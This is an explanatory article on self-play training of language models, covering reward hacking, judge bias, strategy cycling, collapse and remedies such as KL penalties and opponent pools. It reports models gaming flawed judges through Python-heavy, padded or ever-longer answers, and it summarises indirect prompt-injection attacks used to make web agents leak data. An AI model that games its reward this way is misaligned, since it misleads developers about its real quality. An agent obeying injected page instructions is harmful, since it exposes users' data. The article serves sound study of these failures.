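# Reward hacking and collapse when a language model is trained against its own evolving opponent

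## What self-play training is and where its score comes from

Self-play is a way of training a machine-learning model against a copy of itself, an earlier version of itself, or a second model that learns alongside it. It began with programs for board games. Researchers now also use it on large language models, chiefly because human-written training material is expensive and finite, and a model that competes with itself produces its own. They hope that each improvement in the model also gives it a stronger opponent, so that training never becomes too easy. This works only if the score used to pick the winner reflects real quality, and that score is much less reliable for language than for Go.

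### From checkers to negotiation

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) trace self-play to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's 1995 backgammon program. Its most famous success came in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and did not learn from human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*.

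AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it trained. One neural network, helped by a search over possible continuations, picks the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules assign −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network so that it predicts these results better and is more likely to choose the moves that the search favoured, and the adjusted network plays the next games. The two programs differed in how they chose the opponent. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best player so far, which a new network had to beat by a margin of 55% to replace, while AlphaZero always used the latest network. By 2019, self-play had reached the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft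 II, according to *SPADE* (2026).

In an early experiment with language, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) had two agents divide a few books, hats and balls by talking. Each agent had its own private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. When they updated both agents, the conversation drifted away from human language, so they froze one agent and made one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Around the same time, Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents trained to communicate through self-play invented codes that people could not interpret (cited in Liao, Tomlin and Klein, *Efficacy of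 Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, 2024). In the negotiation study, the language could drift because the points depended on how the agents split the items, so any string of words that produced a good split scored as well as English.

The negotiation scores hold a second warning. Against the frozen imitator, the agent that had practised averaged 7.1 points out of 10, where another imitator averaged 5.4. Against people it averaged 4.3, counting failed talks as zero, and the imitator that had never practised averaged 4.7. The practised agent got slightly more out of the deals it closed (6.4 against 6.2) but closed fewer of them. Most of what it had gained was skill at beating one particular partner. (A variant that also planned ahead during the conversation did somewhat better with people.)

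### The loop

A language model is, for training purposes, a policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Self-play changes those probabilities in rounds. *CompassPlay* (2026) sets out a common version with two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them:

1. The proposer reads some starting material, such as past tasks or a seed theorem, and writes a new task.
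2. The solver makes several separate attempts at it.
3. A verifier (a Python interpreter, or the compiler of the proof language Lean) marks each attempt 1 or 0. The average of the marks is the solve rate, *s*.
4. The solver's reward is its marks. The proposer's reward is commonly 1 − *s*, provided that *s* lies strictly between 0 and 1. If two attempts in eight succeed, the proposer earns 0.75. If all eight fail it earns nothing, since the task may be impossible.
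5. Training updates both roles, and the next round starts with a changed solver facing a changed proposer.

For step 5, many of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It draws several outputs for one prompt, scores them, and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every output in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is one reason proposers are trained to produce tasks of medium difficulty.

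DPO (direct preference optimization) instead trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model's probabilities for them. It doesn't need a separate model to score each answer.

The reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training, also appears in the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts probability to outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. Training subtracts this quantity, times a constant β, from the reward. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* that in self-play the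 penalty also stops the proposer from writing meaningless strings that do nothing but make the solver fail.

### Who decides the winner

In Go, the rules determine who wins, and they also push a player to improve in order to remain a difficult opponent, because posing a hard problem generally requires finding a strategically demanding position. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and notes that ordinary questions carry no such guarantee. A Python interpreter can show that the solver's answer was wrong, but not that the question was worth asking.

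When no program can check an answer, a judge has to score it. The judge is often a preference model, which is trained on pairs of answers ranked by people or another AI model and predicts which of two answers they would prefer. It usually gives each answer a number *r* and computes the probability that the first answer wins as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A model that produces such a number is also called a reward model. Other systems prompt a language model to grade answers against written criteria, or use a self-consistency reward, which treats the answer that most of the model's own samples share as correct.

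All of these are stand-ins for what the developers want, which makes reward hacking possible. A model hacks its reward when it raises its training score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this tends to appear late in training. Early on, a higher score usually goes with a better answer. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, and the judge scores these on surface features such as length or a confident tone. Programs that check answers are harder to fool but narrow in what they check. One that checks only the final result gives full marks to a lucky guess even if the reasoning before it is invented. Some theorists reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where true performance falls. The looser sense suits self-play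 better, because a run has already gone wrong if the score rises while the model's ability stays the same.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Liao and colleagues varied how competitive the negotiation task was by giving each player its own item points plus λ times its partner's. At λ = 1 the players cooperate fully, at λ = 0 they play the original game, and at λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing each move at random with equal probability. For certain two-player zero-sum games, mathematicians have proved that self-play leads to optimal strategies, given enough model capacity and computing power. Most language tasks are not games of that kind. The proof also concerns the payoffs as written, so if a flawed judge supplies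 them, optimal play includes exploiting the judge.

### Four forms of self-play for language models

The form of self-play closest to the board-game method compares pairs of answers. In SPIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, a new version of the model learns to prefer human-written answers over those its predecessor gave to the same prompts. The human answer always counts as better, so no grader is needed. In other versions, a preference model picks the better of two answers written by the model being trained.

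In proposer-and-solver training, a model also writes the tasks. The Language Self-Play system of Kuba and colleagues uses a single model for both roles, with a special prompt that makes it act as the proposer. A reward model scores several answers to each query. The solver is rewarded for answers that score above the average for that query, and the proposer receives the negative of the average, so the proposer's reward rises when the solver does worse. With no outside training prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 40.6% of comparisons against the same model before training, about the same as a version trained on a conventional dataset (40.9%). GPT-4o judged those comparisons, so the evidence for the method depends on another model's judgment.

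The source of the score varies a good deal within this form of self-play. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares Absolute Zero and R-Zero side by side. Absolute Zero runs code to obtain ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the models. R-Zero has no outside check. Its solver answers each question several times, and the majority answer counts as correct. Its proposer scores highest when half of the solver's answers match the majority answer.

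In self-play for safety, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out an unsafe answer or an unnecessary refusal, and a defender replies. A judge or a programmed check decides whether the attack worked. A successful attack raises the attacker's score and lowers the defender's. *GPT-Red* (2026) is a large recent example that trains one attacker and a varied collection of defenders at the same time.

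A model can also grade itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each new prompt and then score each one from 0 to 5 against written criteria, averaging three gradings. The best and worst answers became a pair for DPO, and the resulting model wrote and graded the next round. The grader therefore changes with every round, whereas the standard approach keeps the reward model frozen. Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which the researchers take as a sign that the training mostly helps a model use what it already knows. This is self-play only in a loose sense, because the opponent is just the model's own other answers. The danger is that the model has the same blind spots when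 it grades answers as when it writes them.

### A fooled judge, useless tasks and a chase

Yu and colleagues report that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and may then get worse. This pattern has at least three possible causes, each needing a different remedy, and the cause can't be determined from the performance curve alone.

The judge may give high scores to poor answers. Kuba and colleagues found that in some of their runs the solver answered most queries in Python, whether or not code was useful to the person asking, because the reward model they used in those runs scored such answers highly. When this happens, the training score rises but an independent score of the same answers does not.

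The tasks may also become so repetitive that the solver keeps collecting reward but learns very little, even if every mark is correct. When Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, the proposer settled on a small set of question templates. Nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, and standard measures of word overlap missed it. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways such repetition escapes notice. Questions may differ within a batch but come back in later rounds, or they may be worded differently but require the same reasoning skill.

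The players may also cycle through the same strategies without improving overall. Suppose an attacker relies on role-play prompts until the defender learns to resist them, then switches to prompts in a foreign language. The defender trains on those, loses some of its resistance to role-play, and the attacker switches back. This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes and each attack is hard when it is new. Both players keep beating their latest opponent, so the problem becomes visible only when someone tests them against older ones. Developers of game-playing systems worried about the same problem and trained against a mixture of past and present opponents to reduce it.

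### Why a moving opponent differs from a fixed flawed reward

A flawed, frozen reward model is a bad target, but it is a fixed one, so developers can collect the answers it overrates, have people check them, and estimate when further training stops helping. When the opponent is also learning, the training data changes too. The solver's reward is averaged over the questions the proposer currently writes, so it can drop from 0.8 to 0.5 because the questions got harder, even if the solver hasn't changed. It can also stay flat while the solver improves a lot. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer maximizes difficulty for the current solver and the solver maximizes reward on the current pool of tasks, so neither objective includes performance outside that pool.

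Self-play can also reinforce its own errors. Under R-Zero's rules, if the solver answers a question ten times and six samples agree on the same wrong answer, that answer counts as correct and training rewards the error. Because the split is close to even, the proposer earns four-fifths of its maximum reward, which encourages more questions like that one. The next batch then contains more of the questions that teach the solver something false. Once nine samples in ten agree, the question counts as too easy, so the proposer's reward disappears and it moves on to other material, leaving the error firmly in place. A fixed set of prompts could teach the same mistake, but it would not generate more questions that reinforce it.

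Retraining the judge during training does not automatically help. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that keep adapting to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, relays the stronger claim that in self-play, collapse (a lasting fall in the quality or variety of a model's output) is the default outcome whenever either the data gate (the filter on which tasks enter training) or the reward's link to reality fails. "Default" may be too strong, since Kuba and colleagues report that they could continue training more or less indefinitely once they had added a second score for the quality of each exchange. But the frozen reference model supplied this score, so their remedy also relied on a part of the system that was not updated.

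## Choosing the game: why two learning players may circle instead of improving

Whoever sets up self-play has to choose the model's opponent and what counts as a win. The simplest choice is to match the model against its own latest version and have a judge pick the better answer. This assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, an assumption that *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly. It holds in what the paper calls a transitive game, where every player has a rating and the difference between two ratings determines the result. Chess and Go are close enough to transitive for self-play to work well, but rock-paper-scissors is not, and some judgments about written answers may not be either.

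### Three styles in a ring

Suppose a model can answer in one of three styles: brief, detailed or chatty. The judge prefers brief answers to detailed ones 70% of the time, detailed to chatty 70% of the time, and chatty to brief 70% of the time. The win rates are then:

| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Detailed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
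| Chatty | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Equal mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Nothing has to be wrong with the judge for this to happen. Take three equally large groups of readers. One ranks the styles brief, detailed, chatty; another detailed, chatty, brief; the last chatty, brief, detailed. Every reader is consistent, yet two-thirds of them prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to chatty, and two-thirds prefer chatty to brief. (Getting from 67% to the 70% of the example takes a little inconsistency in individual readers as well.)

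A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent the ring, because brief answers would have to score higher than detailed ones, detailed ones higher than chatty ones, and chatty ones higher than brief ones. Trained on equal numbers of comparisons from each pair, it would score all three styles the same and predict 50% for every pair. A developer who uses such a judge therefore avoids this kind of circling, but only by discarding the preferences readers reported. The ring appears when the judge compares two answers directly.

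A model trained to beat its previous version can circle if chatty answers beat brief ones, detailed answers beat chatty ones, and brief answers beat detailed ones, each by 70 to 30. If the first version is brief, the second will be chatty, the third detailed, and the fourth brief again. The training record looks like steady progress because each version beats its predecessor, but every version wins 50% on average against the three styles. Testing against older versions reveals the problem, since the third version wins only 30% of its matches against the first.

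A model that picks one of the three styles at random, with equal probability, wins (50 + 30 + 70)/3 = 50% of the time against brief answers, and also 50% against each of the other two styles. It therefore wins exactly half the time against any rival, which makes the equal mixture the Nash equilibrium of this game. No model can guarantee itself a higher win rate than that.

### The average settles down, the latest model may not

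Real training moves probabilities gradually instead of jumping from one style to the next. A standard rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each style's probability by e^(η × its win rate against the current model) and rescales the results to add up to 1. η sets the step size.

Suppose the model currently answers briefly 50% of the time, in detail 30% and chattily 20%. Against this mix, brief answers win 52%, detailed ones 44% and chatty ones 54%. With η = 1, one step changes the probabilities to about 51%, 28% and 21%. Chatty answers keep gaining until they are common enough for detailed answers to do well. Detailed answers then gain until brief ones do well, and the cycle repeats.

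Smaller steps do not fix this. The product of the three probabilities falls from 0.0300 before the step to 0.0299 after it, and its largest possible value is 0.037, at the equal mixture. In this game every step of the rule lowers the product unless the model is already at the equal mixture, so the model spirals slowly outwards. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that, in the idealized case of infinitely small steps, a broad class of such rules never converges in a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, and instead repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

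The average over the whole run behaves much better. A learner's regret is the extra score it would have earned by sticking to the best single choice from the start, and under a no-regret rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights is such a rule if the step size suits the length of the run. In self-play the model always scores 50% against its own copy, so if its regret is small, no single style would have scored much above 50% against the sequence of models that appeared during training. A style's average score against that sequence equals its score against one model that uses the average of all their probabilities, so no style can beat this average model by much. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the standard bound on regret limits any style to 52.4% against it.

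This guarantee assumes that the game stays the same. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez and Sim (2021) found that even the average may fail to converge when payoffs vary in a regular cycle, although the equilibrium stays fixed. Language-model training often changes the prompts, and sometimes the judge, from round to round, so the guarantee may not carry over.

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) tried several methods for language models on a ring much like the one above, with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. At equilibrium, the three answers have probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative DPO, which runs DPO again on fresh comparisons after each update, jumped between extremes. Each round made the model give the same answer nearly every time, the next batch of comparisons favoured the answer that beats it, and the model switched. Iterative IPO and SPPO circled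 more smoothly because both are equivalent or close to multiplicative weights.

Developers could in principle release the average model, but averaging the weights of several networks does not average their output probabilities. Computing the true average requires having all the saved versions available at once, which Liu and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. Theorists have therefore looked for learning rules whose latest policy converges. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method, for a large family of games, for converting one learning rule into another whose successive policies are the first rule's averages. COMAL solves a series of games, each with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. Its latest policy provably reaches the equilibrium if each game is solved exactly.

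The evidence from an actual language model is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind while its answers grew rapidly longer. The best version from COMAL won 55.9% of comparisons against the best from iterative IPO, and 51.3% against the best from its closest competitor. The same preference model judged both the training and the test, so the results fairly compare how well each method optimizes the judge but don't show whether readers would prefer the answers. Steadily growing length also doesn't look like cycling, which would eventually bring short answers back. The researchers attribute the growth to the method's instability, but a judge that favors long answers would also explain it.

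### When the judge has a favourite

We can add a fourth style to the example, padded answers, which restate the question and make each point twice. Readers prefer each of the other styles to padding 80% of the time, but the judge prefers padding to each of them 80% of the time.

A model that always pads now wins 80% of its comparisons with each other style and ties with itself, so always padding is the only equilibrium. The other three styles still beat one another in a cycle, but this no longer affects the outcome. Training reaches the equilibrium without circling, the latest model matches the average, and every convergence test that relies on this judge gives a perfect result. Yet readers would choose any of the abandoned styles over padding four times out of five.

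Even a slight bias in the judge can determine the equilibrium if it is consistent. If the judge preferred padding to each other style just 51% of the time, always padding would still be the only equilibrium, because it would beat each alternative more than half the time.

High average accuracy is not much of a safeguard either. Suppose the original model pads one answer in a hundred. Only about 2% of the pairs drawn from it then contain one padded and one unpadded answer, so the judge agrees exactly with readers on the other 98%. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) gives a bound that covers this situation. Its method draws a set of answers from a base model and computes the equilibrium among them under an imperfect judge. The paper then uses the duality gap to measure how far the resulting policy is from an equilibrium under people's true preferences. This gap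 is the highest win rate any rival achieves against the policy minus the lowest win rate the policy gets against any rival. For the model that always pads, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The bound is 3 × ε × C, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the base model, and C, the coverage, grows as the answers a policy might come to favour get rarer. If padding is the rarest style, at one in a hundred, C is 100. In the example ε is about 0.08, so the bound comes to 25, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the judge's error is below roughly 0.003. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which the gap grows in proportion to ε × C, so a better algorithm can't remove the problem in general.

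In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in ordinary self-play training. After several iterations the policy may be far from the reference model, while the judge may be accurate only on answers like those the reference model writes. They favour a penalty for moving away from the reference. Liu and colleagues object to such a penalty when the reference stays fixed, because the resulting equilibrium no longer guarantees a 50% win rate. Which of them is right depends largely on how far one trusts the judge, since a guaranteed win rate against rival policies is worth having only if the judge picks the better answer.

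### Keeping old opponents in play

If the judge is sound but the players are circling, the usual remedy is to train the model against earlier versions of its opponent as well as the current one. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a method from around 1950 in which each player chooses the best reply to the whole record of its opponent's past choices.

In the ring, a brief first version again leads to a chatty second one. Against this record, which is half brief and half chatty, chatty answers win 60% of the time, detailed ones 50% and brief ones 40%. The third version therefore stays chatty, whereas training against the latest opponent would have switched it to detailed. Detailed answers do as well as chatty ones only when chatty ones make up two-thirds of the record. The switches become rarer as the record grows, and each style's share approaches one-third. In two-player zero-sum games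 generally, the record converges to an equilibrium, although the choice in any single round may still be one pure style.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019, expanded this idea into a league. Its main agents played against both current and past versions of the league's members, and more often against opponents that still beat them. The league also contained agents called exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Saved copies of the exploiters joined the pool of opponents, so a main agent kept playing against the exploiter that had found a weakness even after fixing it.

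Balduzzi and colleagues compared training against a mixture of opponents with plain self-play in two simpler games, Colonel Blotto and a variant of it, where players divide limited resources among several contests. The mixture greatly outperformed self-play in both. Weighting opponents by their share in the equilibrium worked about as well as weighting them equally. Their own method, which encourages each member of the population to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, did better still. They chose these games because they involve a great deal of circling, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about language tasks.

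Circling in safety training often has a different cause from circling in the ring, where no answer style can beat both of the others, however capable the model is. A defender that alternates between resisting role-play prompts and resisting foreign-language prompts could in principle resist both, and it circles only because it forgets one defense while learning the other. A pool should help more here, because a single policy can do well against every member.

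Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, applied a pool to exactly this kind of forgetting. Their system, ARLAS, trains a model that carries out tasks on web pages and an attacker that hides instructions in those pages, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The agent holds invented personal data such as a password. If it types any of the data into a page, the attacker earns +1 and the agent −1. If the agent finishes its task first, the rewards are reversed. If it fails or runs out of steps, both get −1, so the agent cannot score well by doing nothing. (The researchers call the game zero-sum, although this last case is not.)

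After a warm-up in which both models imitated successful episodes from larger models, training continued with GRPO. In each iteration, the agent faced attackers drawn uniformly at random from all the versions saved so far. The attacker trained only against the latest agent, because training against older agents would have rewarded it for attacks that no longer worked.

On unseen web tasks, with Gemma 3 12B as the starting model, the researchers tested every method's agent against every method's attacker. The average attack success rate was 19% for the untrained agent, 15% for an agent trained without the pool and 12% for one trained with it. Against the strongest attacker, which ARLAS produced, the rates were 55%, 41% and 34%. The agent trained with the pool completed tasks about as often as the one trained without it. Any given attacker succeeded less often as the agent's training went on,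 as one would expect if the agent was not forgetting. But current attackers succeeded more often against current agents over the same period, so a developer who watched only those matches would have thought the agent was getting worse.

The results on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with different tasks and attacks, are less clear. Attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time with the pool and 6.6% without it, compared with 6.3% for the untrained model. A version of SPAG, an earlier method that trains against only the latest opponent, also reached 5.4%, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the pool is critical to robustness. With Qwen3 14B, which was already hard to attack, the rate fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. The pool clearly helped against attackers from the same family of experiments, but it is still uncertain from these numbers whether it helps against unfamiliar attacks.

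A pool also requires the developer to store old opponents and run them during training, and the newest opponent takes up a shrinking share of the agent's practice. With uniform sampling from 15 saved attackers, it appears in one episode in 15. Later systems try to reduce this burden. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which also trains web agents, keeps the attack texts instead of the attacker models and replays them against the current agent to see whether they still work. This saves memory, although a stored text can't adapt to the page the way a stored attacker can. PopuLoRA, a code-generation system described in *Peer Pressure* (2026), evolves a population of small add-on weight sets that share one large base model. *Peer Pressure* itself trains populations of both attackers and defenders for code security, where running the code shows which side won.

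No pool can supply a strategy that none of its members has used. If a pool for the three-style game contains only brief and chatty models, chatty looks like the best style, and no result shows that detailed answers would beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about rock and paper without scissors. Go programs that had played millions of games against themselves still lost to adversaries trained to beat them. A pool also doesn't correct a biased judge. In the example with padding, the padded model beats every saved opponent, and adding more opponents only adds to its recorded wins.

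### Deal or No Deal: when the players should cooperate

Much of what people want from a language model involves cooperation, and the guarantees of zero-sum game theory don't apply to cooperative tasks. In 2024, Liao and colleagues tested how much the choice of objective matters by training models on three versions of their negotiation game: cooperative, semi-competitive (the original rules) and strictly competitive (zero-sum).

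GPT-3.5 played both sides, with only the rules in its prompt. In each round the researchers ran 500 games, kept the dialogues that scored above average, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this up to ten times. They also paid crowdworkers to play a total of 1,175 games against the models.

In the semi-competitive game, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 out of 10 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. In the cooperative game, where the maximum is 19, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy of itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people, although the scores with people began to fall before the tenth round. The untrained model did better with people than with itself in this game because people helped it get past its mistakes.

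Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. At the start, GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games because it submitted impossible proposals and invented items. After training, it reached a deal in 96.4% of semi-competitive games and 91.0% of cooperative ones. Among semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, later versions scored no better than earlier ones (the correlation between training round and score was −0.04). Models that had first trained on example games gained much less from self-play. For one that started from GPT-4's games, the semi-competitive score against people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds, then dropped to 3.6 in the third. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-play can teach a weak model the rules of a cooperative task without degrading its language, at least over ten rounds, but it does little to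 show that self-play teaches negotiation. A current model that already follows the rules would have less to gain.

Average self-play scores are always zero in the strictly competitive game, so the researchers played each version against GPT-4 in 100 games and found no significant improvement. In preliminary tests with people, the model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time. It had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. When both copies make this swap, their proposals still add up correctly and the deal goes through, but the deal fails when the partner follows the actual rules.

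The way the researchers filtered games may have contributed to this, along with competition. Few games in this version produced a positive score, so the researchers also kept games that ended in a valid deal with a score of zero. Training therefore rewarded closing deals, although the game's own rules did not. Under those rules, failed talks give both players zero, so a player who expects to come out behind does better to let them fail. The few dialogues that passed the filter early on happened to contain the swapped proposals, and each later round trained on more of them.

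## Limiting drift when a model competes against its own answers

A developer has to decide how far each round of training may move the model. In one large family of methods, the model's answers to a prompt compete with each other or with a target answer, and training makes the winners more likely. The next round compares answers from the changed model, so small errors in the comparisons can add up. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference version. Some methods use the model's previous version as the reference, which restrains the change in each round, while others use the model as it stood before training, which restrains the total change.

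### SPIN: a game that ends when the model matches its data

In SPIN, the opponent is the model's previous version, and human-written answers always count as better than the opponent's. Chen and colleagues describe each round as two steps. The first trains a scoring function f to score the human answer y above the previous version's answer y′ to the same prompt, by minimizing the average of ℓ(f(y) − f(y′)), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^−t). The second trains the new version to shift probability towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the previous version.

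The best policy under this trade-off multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(f/λ) and rescales. Solving for f gives λ log[new(y)/old(y)] plus a constant, where new(y) and old(y) are the two versions' probabilities for the answer. The new model can therefore act as its own scoring function, and both steps reduce to minimizing one loss:

ℓ( λ log[new(y)/old(y)] − λ log[new(y′)/old(y′)] )

This has the form of the DPO loss, with the human answer as the preferred one and the previous version as the reference model.

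Suppose people answer a certain kind of question with a list 80% of the time, and the model does so 60% of the time. In 32% of pairs the human answer is a list and the model's is prose (0.8 × 0.4), and in 12% the reverse is true, so training pushes the model towards lists. Once the model also writes lists 80% of the time, each kind of pair makes up 16% and the two effects cancel. The same applies to every other feature of the answers. When the model's distribution equals that of the data, any scoring function gives both the same average score, and the loss is lowest if the model stays as it is.

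The example also shows what the penalty for leaving the previous version does. With λ = 1, a round of training that fully minimizes the loss takes the model from 60% lists to exactly 80%. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 91%, the next round brings it back to 60%, and it alternates between the two forever. (Real training takes a limited number of steps per round, which also limits the overshoot.)

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the Ultrachat200k dataset, then trained it with SPIN on 50,000 of the same examples. Its average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further ordinary fine-tuning on the data left the score flat or lowered it. SPIN has no learned judge for the model to exploit, but the model can improve only until its answers match the data, including the data's faults.

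### Playing for a preference model's approval

To get past that ceiling, the model needs a judge that can compare answers nobody has written before. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a preference model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Two policies each write an answer, and each policy's payoff is its probability of winning. The payoffs add to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Each policy maximizes its payoff minus a penalty, which is τ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium because it makes each policy's objective strictly concave. At that equilibrium, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(win rate/τ).

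The main algorithm, Nash-MD, blends the current policy with the reference model by raising their probabilities to the powers 1 − ητ and ητ respectively, multiplying them, and rescaling. The blend is both the opponent and the starting point for the update, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × its win rate against the blend). Blending therefore pulls the policy toward the reference model in every round. A variant, Nash-EMA, plays against a moving average of past models, a technique that the safety-training system AdvGame also uses.

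SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), drops the reference model. It applies the multiplicative-weights rule from the three-style ring to a language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares them to estimate win(y), each answer's win rate against the current model. Training then minimizes the average of

( log[new(y)/old(y)] − η(win(y) − ½) )²

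With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons gets a target of 0.2, which makes it about 22% more likely. An answer that wins half the time keeps its old probability.

Small steps like these add up. In the padding example, the judge picks the padded answer 80% of the time. If the other three styles are equally common, a padded answer's win rate is always 30 percentage points above theirs, so with η = 1 each SPPO round multiplies the odds of padding by e^0.3, or about 1.35. A model that starts by padding 1% of its answers pads more than half of them after 16 rounds and 99% after 31.

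With Nash learning's penalty, padding levels off at 17% of answers if τ = 0.1 and at 80% if τ = 0.05. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* used τ = 0.008 in its experiments, at which the model would pad practically every answer. Padding every answer gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the reference model. At τ = 0.008, the penalty for this divergence is equivalent to less than 4 percentage points of win rate, far less than the model gains from the judge's bias. The penalty strength needed therefore depends on how biased the judge is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

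Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the same kind of game to image generators. They penalize distance from the previous policy to keep training stable, and distance from the reference model to limit reward hacking. SPPO has only the first penalty, which limits how fast the model drifts but not how far.

### Nine rounds of SPPO

The original SPPO experiments ran for three rounds. Tang and colleagues repeated them with the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the same small judge, PairRM, but continued for nine rounds. They tested each version of the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers.

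| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 26.4% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.8% | 29.2% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 31.0% | 28.0% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 28.3% | 22.9% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 28.6% | 24.5% | 3,402 |

A developer who looked only at the raw win rate would have stopped at round 6, but the length-controlled rate had peaked at round 3. By the end, the answers were almost twice as long as in the first round, and the length-controlled rate had fallen below its starting value.

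Tang and colleagues suspect over-optimization, in which the training judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The training record can't confirm this, because a model's win rate against its own answers is always 50%. Checking would require using PairRM to compare every version with a fixed opponent, and the published results do not include that test. Overfitting could also explain part of the decline, because a nine-round run has to reuse prompts. The researchers split about 60,000 prompts into three sets and used one per round.

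Earlier work does show the two scores diverging. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which performance on the true objective began to fall once optimization against a flawed reward had moved the model too far from its starting point.

Answers commonly grow longer under other methods too. Under iterative DPO, the Mistral model's answers grew from 1,723 to 2,189 characters in three rounds, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.8% to 24.2% and then fell to 22.3%. The win rate of Yuan and colleagues' Self-Rewarding models doubled over three versions, but their answers also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so some of that gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

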